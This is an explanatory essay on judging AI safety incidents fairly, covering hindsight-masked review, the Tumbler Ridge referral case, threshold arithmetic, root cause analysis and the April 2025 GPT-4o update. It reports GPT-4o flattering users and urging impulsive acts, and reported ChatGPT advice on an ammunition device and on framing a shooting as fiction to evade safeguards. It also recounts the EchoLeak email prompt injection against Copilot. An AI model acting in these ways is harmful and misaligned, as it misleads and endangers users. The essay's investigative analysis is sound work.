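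Jia also attached false dates to real data. The pessimism tended to follow the false date, even though the figures came from another period. The effect was largest in Claude Haiku 4.5, at 49.5 percentage points. These models were partly relying on what they remembered about the date and giving too little weight to the evidence.

Most flagged conversations never reach the news, so their outcomes can't be in a model's training data. Cases like Tumbler Ridge are exceptions, and they are also where a fair judgment matters most to the people involved. A model trained after the press coverage might recognise such a case from a town and a month. Replacing calendar dates with "day 12" and "day 21" removes one of these clues and helps protect privacy, but the outcome is still in the model's training data.

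Before the review, a team can test whether its model already knows the outcome. In an example from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model was asked, without any documents, whether Amazon's capital spending rose in the third quarter of 2020. It gave a probability of about 97% that spending rose, and spending had risen sharply. A review team could ask its model what happened in a particular town that spring. If the model describes the attack, the team needs a model whose training ended earlier. A blank answer is less conclusive, because a model that can't recall an event on request may still recognise it in the conversation.

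### Summaries that give the ending away

A company that uses an older model, starts a fresh session and deletes every mention of the attack may still not hide the outcome. Recent evidence from medicine suggests that the remaining text can reveal it.

AI researchers often test diagnostic models on hospital records that a person or a model has turned into short cases, with the diagnosis removed. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) looked for traces of the answer in such cases, using records of 27,489 emergency admissions. For 1,053 of them, they compared three descriptions of the same patient. The first used only information that existed when the patient arrived or that described the patient's earlier health. The second was a summary that a model had written from the later record, and the third was the history in the hospital's discharge notes.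 Four language models then chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The table shows how often they were right.

| Text the models read | Original text | Diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Information from arrival and before | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written from the later record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The summaries had already passed a filter meant to reject any that stated the diagnosis. Deleting the remaining diagnosis terms made every description harder to diagnose from but barely changed the gaps between them. Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps in another 1,091 cases. Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the style of the summaries didn't explain the gaps either.

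Part of the gap is legitimate, because some of the extra detail in the later texts would have come from questions a doctor asked when the patient arrived. Zhu and colleagues had no notes written at that moment, so they can't say whether patients mentioned the telling symptoms then or whether somebody who knew the diagnosis picked them out later. They therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

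Hindsight could plausibly enter a summary through the writer's choice of which details to keep, since Fischhoff's students found different details relevant when they knew the ending. In the harbour-town case, a summary written after a break-in might read, "User with a grievance against a former manager watched the manager's home at night, then asked about gaps in workplace security." One written before anybody knew the outcome might read, "User struggling after losing a job asked for help with a complaint, described sleeping badly and sitting in his car near his former manager's house, and later asked about cameras in a staff car park." Both are reasonably accurate and neither mentions a break-in, but most readers could still guess which man was arrested.

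*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can detect bias in news articles, lists typical signs of hindsight, such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known". It also lists citing early warnings while leaving out the uncertainty of the time. An editor can quickly find and delete the phrases. To correct the omission, the editor would need to restore the letter of complaint, the sleepless nights and the other ordinary messages that made the threat hard to see.

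It is safer for software to summarise each conversation when it is flagged, before anyone knows the outcome, and to store that summary unchanged. If a case has no early summary, a masked review should use the original messages up to the moment of the decision. Reviewers may still guess that something terrible happened, simply because someone asked them to review the conversation. The team can make that guess less reliable by mixing in similar conversations that ended harmlessly.

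## Judging a past decision by what was known at the time

In the harbour-town case, a reviewer banned the man's account and didn't refer him to the police. A team that wants to know whether that decision was reasonable should hide what he did next until everyone has judged the case. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but no AI company appears to have published results from using them together on flagged conversations.

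### Freezing the record

When the company decides a case, it should record separately what the reviewer opened and what the reviewer could have opened. Suppose the reviewer read the last 30 messages, and the mention of the night in the parked car was 200 messages further up. The team can judge the reviewer from those 30 messages, but to judge the company it also needs to know that the reviewer could have opened the rest with one click and had four minutes per case.

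The record should include the referral threshold in force that day, the length of the queue and anything colleagues recommended. Colleagues' recommendations are particularly valuable because they were written without knowing what would happen. If nobody saved the record at the time, the team can often rebuild it from timestamped logs, but it should mark any part it had to guess.

Someone who won't be judging the case then prepares a packet for the reviewers. It contains the original messages up to the minute of the decision, with names replaced. The packet uses original messages instead of a summary because a summary written after a break-in tends to reveal the break-in. It needs to include both the user's messages and the model's replies. Rijo describes a Brazilian man whom police arrested after a referral from OpenAI, and whose lawyer argues that investigators received only his queries,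 without ChatGPT's replies. In the harbour-town case, the replies would show whether the model had been calming the man down or encouraging him.

Smaller clues can also reveal the outcome. A file named "incident", a note asking someone to phone the legal department, and unusually heavy redaction all suggest that something went wrong. Every packet should therefore have the same layout and level of redaction.

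### Mixing in harmless cases

The team adds the packet to, say, nine others from the same month in which the detector raised a similar flag and no harm is known to have followed. (Some of those users may have hurt somebody without the company hearing about it.) The team doesn't tell the reviewers whether any of the ten cases ended badly, or how many did.

If one packet in ten led to an attack, attacks are far more common in the set than in an ordinary day's queue. Reviewers who suspect this will give higher probabilities than they would at work. If the team has an estimate of how often such flags usually lead to violence, it should share it with the reviewers. It should also pay more attention to how reviewers rank the cases than to the exact probabilities they give.

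### Recording a judgment before the outcome

Each reviewer works alone and writes down how likely the user is to hurt somebody in the next year. Most of the chances are tiny, so a scale from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000 works better than percentages. The reviewer adds one reason to think the user is dangerous and one reason to think he isn't, then decides what to do under the guidance that applied at the time.

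The team separately asks what the guidance should have required. Otherwise, it can't tell a reviewer who broke a good rule from one who correctly followed a bad one. The answers are final once given.

If five of six reviewers judging the harbour-town packet would ban the man without a referral, as the original reviewer did, the decision was an ordinary one. It would be unfair to blame the person who made it, even if the man later attacked his manager. If all six would have called the police, the original reviewer probably overlooked something or was rushed. An even split suggests that the guidance doesn't settle cases like this. But six reviewers is a small panel. Even if they all agree, up to about 39% of all reviewers could disagree with them, by the usual 95% standard.

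The other nine packets are needed to interpret these answers. A reviewer who would refer the man, but also six of the nine harmless users, may refer most people. If the company had used that reviewer's standard, it would have caught the man but also referred most of the users in its queue to the police.

At 20 minutes a packet, the exercise takes 20 hours of staff time. That is too much for routine decisions but not much for one that may end somebody's career or change a company-wide rule.

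### Revealing what happened

Just before the reveal, the team asks the reviewers which packet they suspect and why. Some may pick out the right case from the man's own messages, which is fair because the original reviewer could have done the same. If any pick it out from the redactions, the masking has failed and the team should discount their answers.

The team then reveals the outcome and asks what information would have made the reviewers more worried, and whether the company could have had it. The night in the parked car was in the log, so the company could show reviewers more of the history, or a better summary of it. If the man had a second account, the company might have been able to link the two. But if the manager had already complained to the police, the company could not have known.

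Hindsight is useful at this stage because it helps people think of possible signals, but they will think of too many. The team should look for each signal in the nine harmless cases, and then in a much larger sample, before anyone builds a detector around it.

### When everyone knows the ending

Masking the outcome fails when a case has been widely reported. Nobody at OpenAI could now read the flagged messages from the Tumbler Ridge case without knowing how it ended, and a recent language model's training data may include the outcome too. In a small company, masking can fail for any serious incident because colleagues talk about it.

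The team can still compare the decision with others from the same period, since staff made all of them before anyone knew about the attack. Suppose the company referred 20 accounts to the police that month. If the notorious account had a higher recorded risk score than 15 of them, the company departed from its own standard. If it scored lower than all 20 and lower than 300 others that the company didn't refer, the decision was consistent, and the team should examine the standard instead.

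Masking also can't reveal a blind spot that every reviewer shares. Six people with the same training may all think that a threat needs a named victim. It would help to include an outsider or two, such as someone who assesses threats for schools.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on "what we could see at that time", the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

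On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

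Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, also describes changes to the referral criteria. OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to help refine them. It had also introduced the flexibility about target, means and timing that its April post described. O'Leary wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June account if the company discovered it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town that spring for not alerting the police.

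Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm leading the cases, the complaints allege that a specialised safety team saw a credible and specific threat and urged the company's leaders to notify the RCMP, Canada's national police force, but that the leaders overruled the team.

Thirty people who had been at the school filed further suits on 2 September. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported the plaintiffs' new allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, had overridden the recommendation. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but can't vouch for directly.

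OpenAI denies it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane was not involved in the original referral decision and that investigators don't report to him. Kwon also called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors play a part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether an investigator recommended a referral.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then filed its own suit, arguing that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing,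 mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. No court had yet tested the allegations.

The dispute has since shifted to access to the evidence. In October, OpenAI asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the attacker's chat logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about explosives and other weapons, because OpenAI had not given compelling reasons to keep the logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) adds that the judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT replied to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

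Some of those replies had already leaked. The American magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the attacker had 3D-printed, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. If these reports are right, the model's behaviour needs a review at least as much as the referral decision does.

### What the case can show

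The public record doesn't yet show whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable. The logs will help only if readers separate what she wrote before the ban from anything she wrote on the second account, which the June reviewers could not have seen. Readers will also need the criteria the reviewers applied and any recommendation they made. Most people will now read the early messages with the ammunition device in mind.

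The claim that leaders overruled the safety team would be strong evidence if the court found it true, because the team would have recognised the danger without knowing about the attack. Even then, it would matter how often the team recommended referrals. Rejecting one of five recommendations that year would be a different kind of decision from rejecting one of five hundred. A company can answer such questions only if staff feel safe enough to disagree and it records their disagreements at the time.

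O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is plausible, but the people who reached that conclusion knew about the attack. The experts' work on the criteria apparently began before February, which makes it less likely that OpenAI simply wrote a rule to fit the case, though O'Leary also credits "continued learnings", which may include lessons from the attack. If the criteria had already changed, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned for violence under the old ones, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any such check. Any company that lowers its threshold should recheck the accounts it has already banned, because some of those users may still be dangerous.

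British Columbia's claim that a call could have prevented the attack is hard to dispute because it is only a claim about what was possible. How likely a call was to prevent the attack depends on what the police would have done with a teenager's chat messages eight months beforehand, and there is little public evidence about that.

The second account is a clearer lesson. OpenAI banned a user it considered dangerous, she opened another account, and the company found out only after her name was in the news. Anyone could see without hindsight that a ban protects people poorly if the user can easily return.

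### Counting the extra referrals

The claim that a new rule would have caught a past attack is weak evidence that the rule is a good one, even though the claim may well be true. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a company flags 1 million accounts for violence, and 10 of their users go on to attack somebody. Investigators study those 10 and find a warning sign, such as an interest in previous attackers, in 8 of them. The sign also appears in 1% of the other 999,990 accounts, or about 10,000. A rule that refers everyone with the sign therefore produces 10,008 referrals, of which 8 concern a future attacker:

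8 / (8 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 1,250

The sign is 80 times more common among attackers, which makes it an unusually good predictor. It raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. But attackers are so rare that more than 99.9% of the people the company reports would not be planning an attack.

The company could also require a second sign, such as an attempt to get a weapon. Suppose 6 of the 8 attackers with the first sign also show the second, as do 3% of the 10,000 other users with the first sign. The table compares the possible rules.

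| Accounts the company refers | Referrals | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker | Extra referrals per extra attacker, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with both signs | 306 | 6 | 51 | – |
| Those with the first sign | 10,008 | 8 | 1,251 | 4,851 |
| Every flagged account | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 494,996 |

If an attacker showed both signs, all of these rules "would have caught it", including the absurd one that reports a million people. That statement doesn't show how many referrals each rule would produce, which is the main difference between them.

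Catching one past attacker also gives little information about how many future attackers a rule would find. Even if a company wrote the rule before the attack, a rule that finds only 5% of attackers could have caught that one. If the company wrote it afterwards, the success is almost meaningless, because nobody would propose a rule that missed the case they had in mind. The figures in the example are also uncertain because they come from so few cases. Finding a sign in 8 of 10 attackers is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

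Before adopting a new rule, a company can estimate how many more people it would refer by applying the old and new criteria to a random sample of last year's flags, without telling the reviewers which accounts later caused trouble. In a sample of 10,000 from the example's million, the looser rule would refer about 100 people and the stricter one about three. The company can multiply the difference by 100 to estimate the total, and read some of the 97 extra cases to see who these people are.

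OpenAI has published only part of what an outsider would need for this comparison. It reported more than 200 referrals in a quarter but gave no figure from before the criteria changed and, as Rijo points out, did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. That may be right, but an outsider can't tell from the total how many referrals involved real plots.

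### The case for a lower threshold

A threshold that produces thousands of mistaken reports can still be worth having if the harm is bad enough. The company should make a referral when:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance that the user is planning an attack, s is the chance that the police would stop it, H is the harm of the attack, and c is the harm of a mistaken report.

Moving from the stricter rule in the example to the looser one adds 9,702 referrals and finds two more attackers, so p is about 1 in 4,851. If the police stop a quarter of the attacks they hear about, and each attack would kill eight people, the extra referrals save four lives on average, or one life for about every 2,400 mistaken reports. If each attacker would kill one person, the extra referrals save one life for about every 19,400 mistaken reports. A company can therefore reasonably use a lower threshold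 for a possible school shooting than for a threat against one former manager.

Weighing 2,400 mistaken reports against one death is hard, but it is easier if both are measured in days lost. If each victim loses 50 years of life, the looser rule is worthwhile as long as the average mistaken report does less harm than the loss of about seven and a half days. A short visit from a polite officer does much less harm than that. The Brazilian man spent 54 days in custody and left with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies the accusation, and no trial has settled it. If more than about one in seven mistaken reports led to a detention that long, the looser rule would do more harm than good, even counting only the time in custody.

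At ten hours per case, the extra referrals would also keep almost 60 police officers busy for a year. Officers who repeatedly find nothing may stop taking the reports seriously, which would lower s for the real ones. If users learn that angry messages often reach the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have calmed down.

On the other hand, many of the people the calculation counts as mistakes may need attention anyway. Somebody who shows a warning sign but never attacks a school might be planning to hurt a partner or themselves, and a well-handled visit could help. The value of s may also be much higher than a quarter when the attacker is a teenager living at home, because a parent who hears from the police can lock up the guns.

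The strongest objection to simply lowering the threshold is that a company has options between banning someone and calling the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and to pause accounts after several such chats. A company could also use the lower threshold to choose which users a specialist reviews, and refer to the police only those who still seem dangerous. At 30 minutes each, reading the 10,008 accounts would take three people about a year. The specialists could look for the second sign themselves, and for returning users, before anyone sends police to someone's home.

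## Finding contributing factors instead of one root cause

A panel may agree that banning the man in the harbour town was reasonable and still not know why the model told him where the cameras usually are. Hospitals investigate such questions with *root cause analysis* (RCA), a family of methods for finding out how and why a serious incident happened so that staff can prevent another. According to Behrhorst, Gale and Van's *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (2025), the accrediting body for American hospitals has required RCA for their most serious incidents since 1997, but many hospitals came to treat it as a formality.

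### How an RCA works, and where it goes wrong

Once an incident counts as serious, the hospital puts together a team from several professions. The team collects medical records, rotas and written statements, interviews the people involved, and works out what happened and in what order. It then looks for causes and writes an action plan. When Peerally and colleagues assessed the method in 2017, British teams had 60 days to complete this work and American teams had 45.

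They describe a real case in which an experienced eye surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards and redid the procedure safely. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room, an assistant had brought the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, ran training, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and put it into another patient.

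Peerally and colleagues name eight problems with how hospitals use RCA, starting with the name, which suggests there is one root cause to find. Teams look for it and produce a neat story in which one thing led to the next, even though several conditions usually combined to cause the incident. The quality of the work is also poor, because hospitals mostly give it to local staff, who seldom have a professional accident investigator's training in interviewing and data analysis.

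Local staff also have to keep working with the people they investigate, so a team may stop looking once it finds a cause that suits everybody. The paper calls this "political hijack". In a case that Peerally and Dixon-Woods discuss in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (2018), an anaesthetist gave a kidney transplant patient 30,000 units of a blood thinner instead of 3,000, and the patient lost the new kidney. The influential surgeon complained angrily about incompetence. The hospital dismissed the anaesthetist, the RCA's conclusions covered only his mistake, and nobody changed whatever had made it easy to give ten times the dose.

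Teams also tend to recommend weak actions such as reminders, the staff who reported an incident often hear nothing back, and each hospital studies its incidents separately. Hospitals confuse their staff about blame by promising not to assign any while disciplinary cases continue. The last problem is the "problem of many hands", in which an incident may depend on a drug company or equipment supplier that the hospital can't control, so the team gives the hospital a job that only that company could do.

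An AI company could easily have all eight problems. Its investigators would be colleagues of the people who trained the model, and they might be more comfortable blaming a case reviewer than a senior researcher's favourite training method. The problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread across several parties, is also common, since one company may build an app on a second company's model and buy its content filter from a third.

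### Five whys and two roots

One popular way to do an RCA is the *five whys*, which comes from Toyota's car factories. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then asks why about each answer in turn. The fifth answer is supposed to be the root cause. In the table, two analysts apply the method to the harbour-town conversation. Their answers are invented, but all could be true at once.

| Question | First analyst | Second analyst |
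|---|---|---|
| Why did the man get a useful answer about cameras? | The model treated his question as an ordinary one | Nobody stepped in before he asked it |
| Why? | The model gave his latest message far more weight than the earlier ones | The detector didn't flag the night in the parked car |
| Why? | Few of its training conversations lasted for weeks | The detector looked for threats, and that message contained none |
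| Why? | Long conversations cost more to label | Its training examples came from accounts already banned for threats |
| Why? | The company pays its labellers a fixed sum per conversation | Nobody reads unflagged conversations to see what the detector misses |

The first analyst would change how the company pays its labellers, and the second would start sampling unflagged conversations. Neither has made a mistake. They answered the first question differently, and the method gives no reason to prefer either answer. A third analyst might have asked why the case reviewer saw only the last 30 messages, and concluded that the root cause was the staffing budget.

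Whichever root cause the company picks, fixing it leaves the other chain of causes in place. For example, if the company pays labellers properly for long conversations, the detector will still miss another case like that of the man in the parked car.

The fifth answer isn't necessarily the best place to act either. Changing the labellers' pay might take a year to affect the model, and might not affect it much. If engineers could get the model to take earlier messages into account, that would help regardless of why it had ignored them. A distant cause can still be worth fixing if it contributes to many different incidents, but analysts can't establish that from one chain of questions. The number five is also arbitrary, since an analyst who skips an obvious step has one more question left and reaches a different root cause.

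The exercise is quick and teaches people not to stop at the first answer. It seems fine for a training session but unsuitable for an investigation.

### The case for doing it better

Some of the evidence favours RCA. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, an overview from the US government's patient safety site, cites a 2013 study of Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Hospitals that did fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of harmful events than those that did more. *How to perform a root cause analysis* (Charles, Hood and colleagues, 2016) goes further and says that thorough RCAs have reduced surgical errors in many specialties.

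The veterans' hospitals that did more RCAs may simply have been better run. As evidence against RCA, Peerally and Dixon-Woods cite a study of 302 RCAs over eight years, in which similar events, such as objects left inside patients, kept happening after the hospital had acted on the recommendations. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because the events may still have become rarer. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that international guidance still recommends RCA, while researchers question whether it prevents recurrence.

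Peerally and colleagues call RCA promising, but they criticize hospitals for copying it from industries such as aviation without what made it work there, above all trained investigators. England has since set up HSSIB, whose professional investigators can compare similar incidents at many hospitals.

The best-known reform is RCA2 ("RCA squared"), in which the second A stands for action. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends a team of four to six people who took no part in the event but interview those who did. The team starts within 72 hours of the decision that a review is needed, and its members do the work during their normal hours. The hospital chooses incidents, including close calls, by risk, and its leaders check that the actions get done. The foundation considers an RCA pointless if nobody carries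 out the actions or measures whether they worked.

An AI company could copy most of this. The team might include someone who trains models, someone who maintains the detector, a case reviewer who wasn't involved in the decision, and a trained investigator to lead them. The 72-hour limit suits interviews and saving records, but the comparison with similar conversations can be done later.

Behrhorst and colleagues describe two newer variations. One is a short meeting held as soon as possible after the event. In one study, this raised incident reporting by 52%, which suggests that staff trusted the process more but doesn't show that patients were safer. The other, Success Cause Analysis, applies the same methods to cases that went well. A review team might similarly study the conversations in which the model declined to discuss cameras.

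Other reformers would replace the model of causation itself. In the systems approach that Peerally and Dixon-Woods describe, the parts of an organisation keep each other within safe limits through rules and feedback, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. The investigator asks who was supposed to notice a problem, what information they had, and whether they could have stopped it. For example, if a training team changes how it scores answers, a launch team has to be able to see the effect on the model. Peerally and Dixon-Woods offer no evidence that the approach prevents more incidents than an ordinary root cause analysis, but it does make investigators less likely to stop at one person's mistake.

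### Three kinds of factor, and a fourth

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework that makes the search for contributing factors more concrete. The framework is designed for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, but much of it also works for chatbots.

Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three kinds. *System factors* come from how developers built the AI: its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt, and the surrounding software that passes text in and out. These stay the same from one conversation to the next, so one of them can cause a whole class of incidents. *Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the AI handles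 the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

The cognitive error comes last in the sequence, and the other factors help produce it. An investigator who writes "the model misunderstood the user" has described the error but still has to explain what caused it.

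The framework covers only the AI and its surroundings. Aviation investigators also study the organisation, almost always examining decisions about maintenance, training and communication as well as the part that broke. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that AI investigators should do the same. The incident report form that Sidhu and colleagues propose includes "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps" among its contributing factors. It also has an "unknown" box, which every such form should have.

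With organisational factors added, the harbour-town case might look like this.

| Kind of factor | What may have contributed | Records that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that rewarded direct answers | Training documentation, the log of changes to the model, the system prompt |
| Contextual | The conversation had grown so long that the software no longer passed the oldest messages to the model | The exact text the model received, with any stored memories |
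| Cognitive | The model failed to connect the cameras with the parked car, or connected them and answered anyway | The reply, and the model's written reasoning if it produced any |
| Organisational | Nobody tested the model on conversations lasting weeks | Test plans, launch decisions, staff messages from the time |

The records matter because different factors can produce the same transcript. If the software had dropped the message about the parked car, extra training would not have helped the model connect it with the cameras. The investigator can check whether this happened by reading the text the model received, which may differ from what the man saw on his screen.

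The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how a lack of such records limits analysis. Researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software hadn't filtered out the malicious text and that an attacker could get an email into the inbox. They couldn't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed it anyway. Developers would address the first error by separating the user's words more clearly from everyone else's, and the second by changing the training.

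The model's written reasoning might settle the question, but models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full activity logs for an initial period, and to keep them longer if an investigation begins. They also want developers to log changes to data, feedback, training methods and software for every new version.

A search for contributing factors can turn up too many. A patient investigator could find fifty in the harbour-town case, and a list of fifty is as useless as a single root cause because nobody will act on it. To shorten the list, the team can ask of each factor whether the incident would have been less likely without it, and which record supports that. A factor with no supporting record stays on the list, marked as a guess. The team shouldn't spend much time categorising factors. Ezell and colleagues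 point out that a badly designed reward could count as a system factor or a contextual one, and they advise using whichever label helps to find a fix.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case for trying out this method is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI later said that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user jokingly suggested opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times.

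By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy changed within the week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave essentially one cause, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The longer postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that may have combined, and a launch process that missed the result. The later account is much more useful because the first would have led to a single fix.

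#### What changed in the model

The system factors begin with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The scores combine several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

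An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. Two changes, one of which adds a signal based on thumbs-ups, each shift the scores 2 points towards the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 1 point higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher and training pushes the model towards it.

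Engineers who tested each change separately and recorded only that it passed would see nothing wrong. If they had also recorded the margin, they would have seen that each change reduced it from 3 points to 1, which is a good reason to test the two together.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. When training pushes only gently towards higher scores, the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief is roughly:

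β × p × (1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

Here β is how strong the training is, and p is how often the model agreed before it. If the model agreed 20% of the time, β is 0.5, and agreeing scores 0.5 higher on average, the rate rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, from 20% to 24%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. A reward that favours flattery therefore does the most damage where the model already agreed about half the time.

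Shapira and colleagues also had publicly available reward models score replies to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, 64 replies agreed with the user and 64 corrected the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of many replies, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

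They suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also scores the answer. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like an answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets users score answers to their own questions, so OpenAI's suspicion of it is reasonable. This doesn't prove that the button caused the April problem, since OpenAI hasn't published the scores or a version of the model trained without that signal.

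#### The user's memory and the model's mistake

More recent work is a reason to look for causes beyond the button. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three possible sources of sycophancy. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or some doubt.

In three collections of human ratings, people only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, which won more often than it lost by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreeing was right, and it also depended on who was rating. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection designed to cover diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

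The second source was an AI judge instructed to reward qualities such as supportiveness. The researchers chose 20 qualities likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on each. These models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities.

Personal information had the largest effect. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of another person made little difference.

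This matters for the April case because memory was one of the things OpenAI had changed. OpenAI wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in Meta's study were artificial and much tidier than real memories, so we can't use them to tell how much memory contributed in April. An investigator should still treat memory as an unresolved contextual factor and compare complaints from users with memory on and users with memory off.

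The cognitive error is harder to identify. In the cereal example, the model may have failed to detect that the idea was silly, or it may have prioritized pleasing the user over saying so. Most of the complaints fit the second explanation better, but we can't distinguish the two from the replies alone.

#### Why nobody stopped the launch

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. So did its *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while a flattering chatbot harms people who have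 no bad intentions.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this one felt slightly off. The company had to choose between their impression and the good metrics, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

The New York Times reported that by April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the one that did best in the A/B test, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return daily, according to four employees. OpenAI says it watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That's partly true, but people also return to someone who flatters them, so a higher return rate could mean a better model or just a more flattering one. The reporting doesn't show that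 a deadline or an order from above forced the launch. An investigator who wanted to list launch pressure as a factor would need the messages in which people argued for and against releasing HH.

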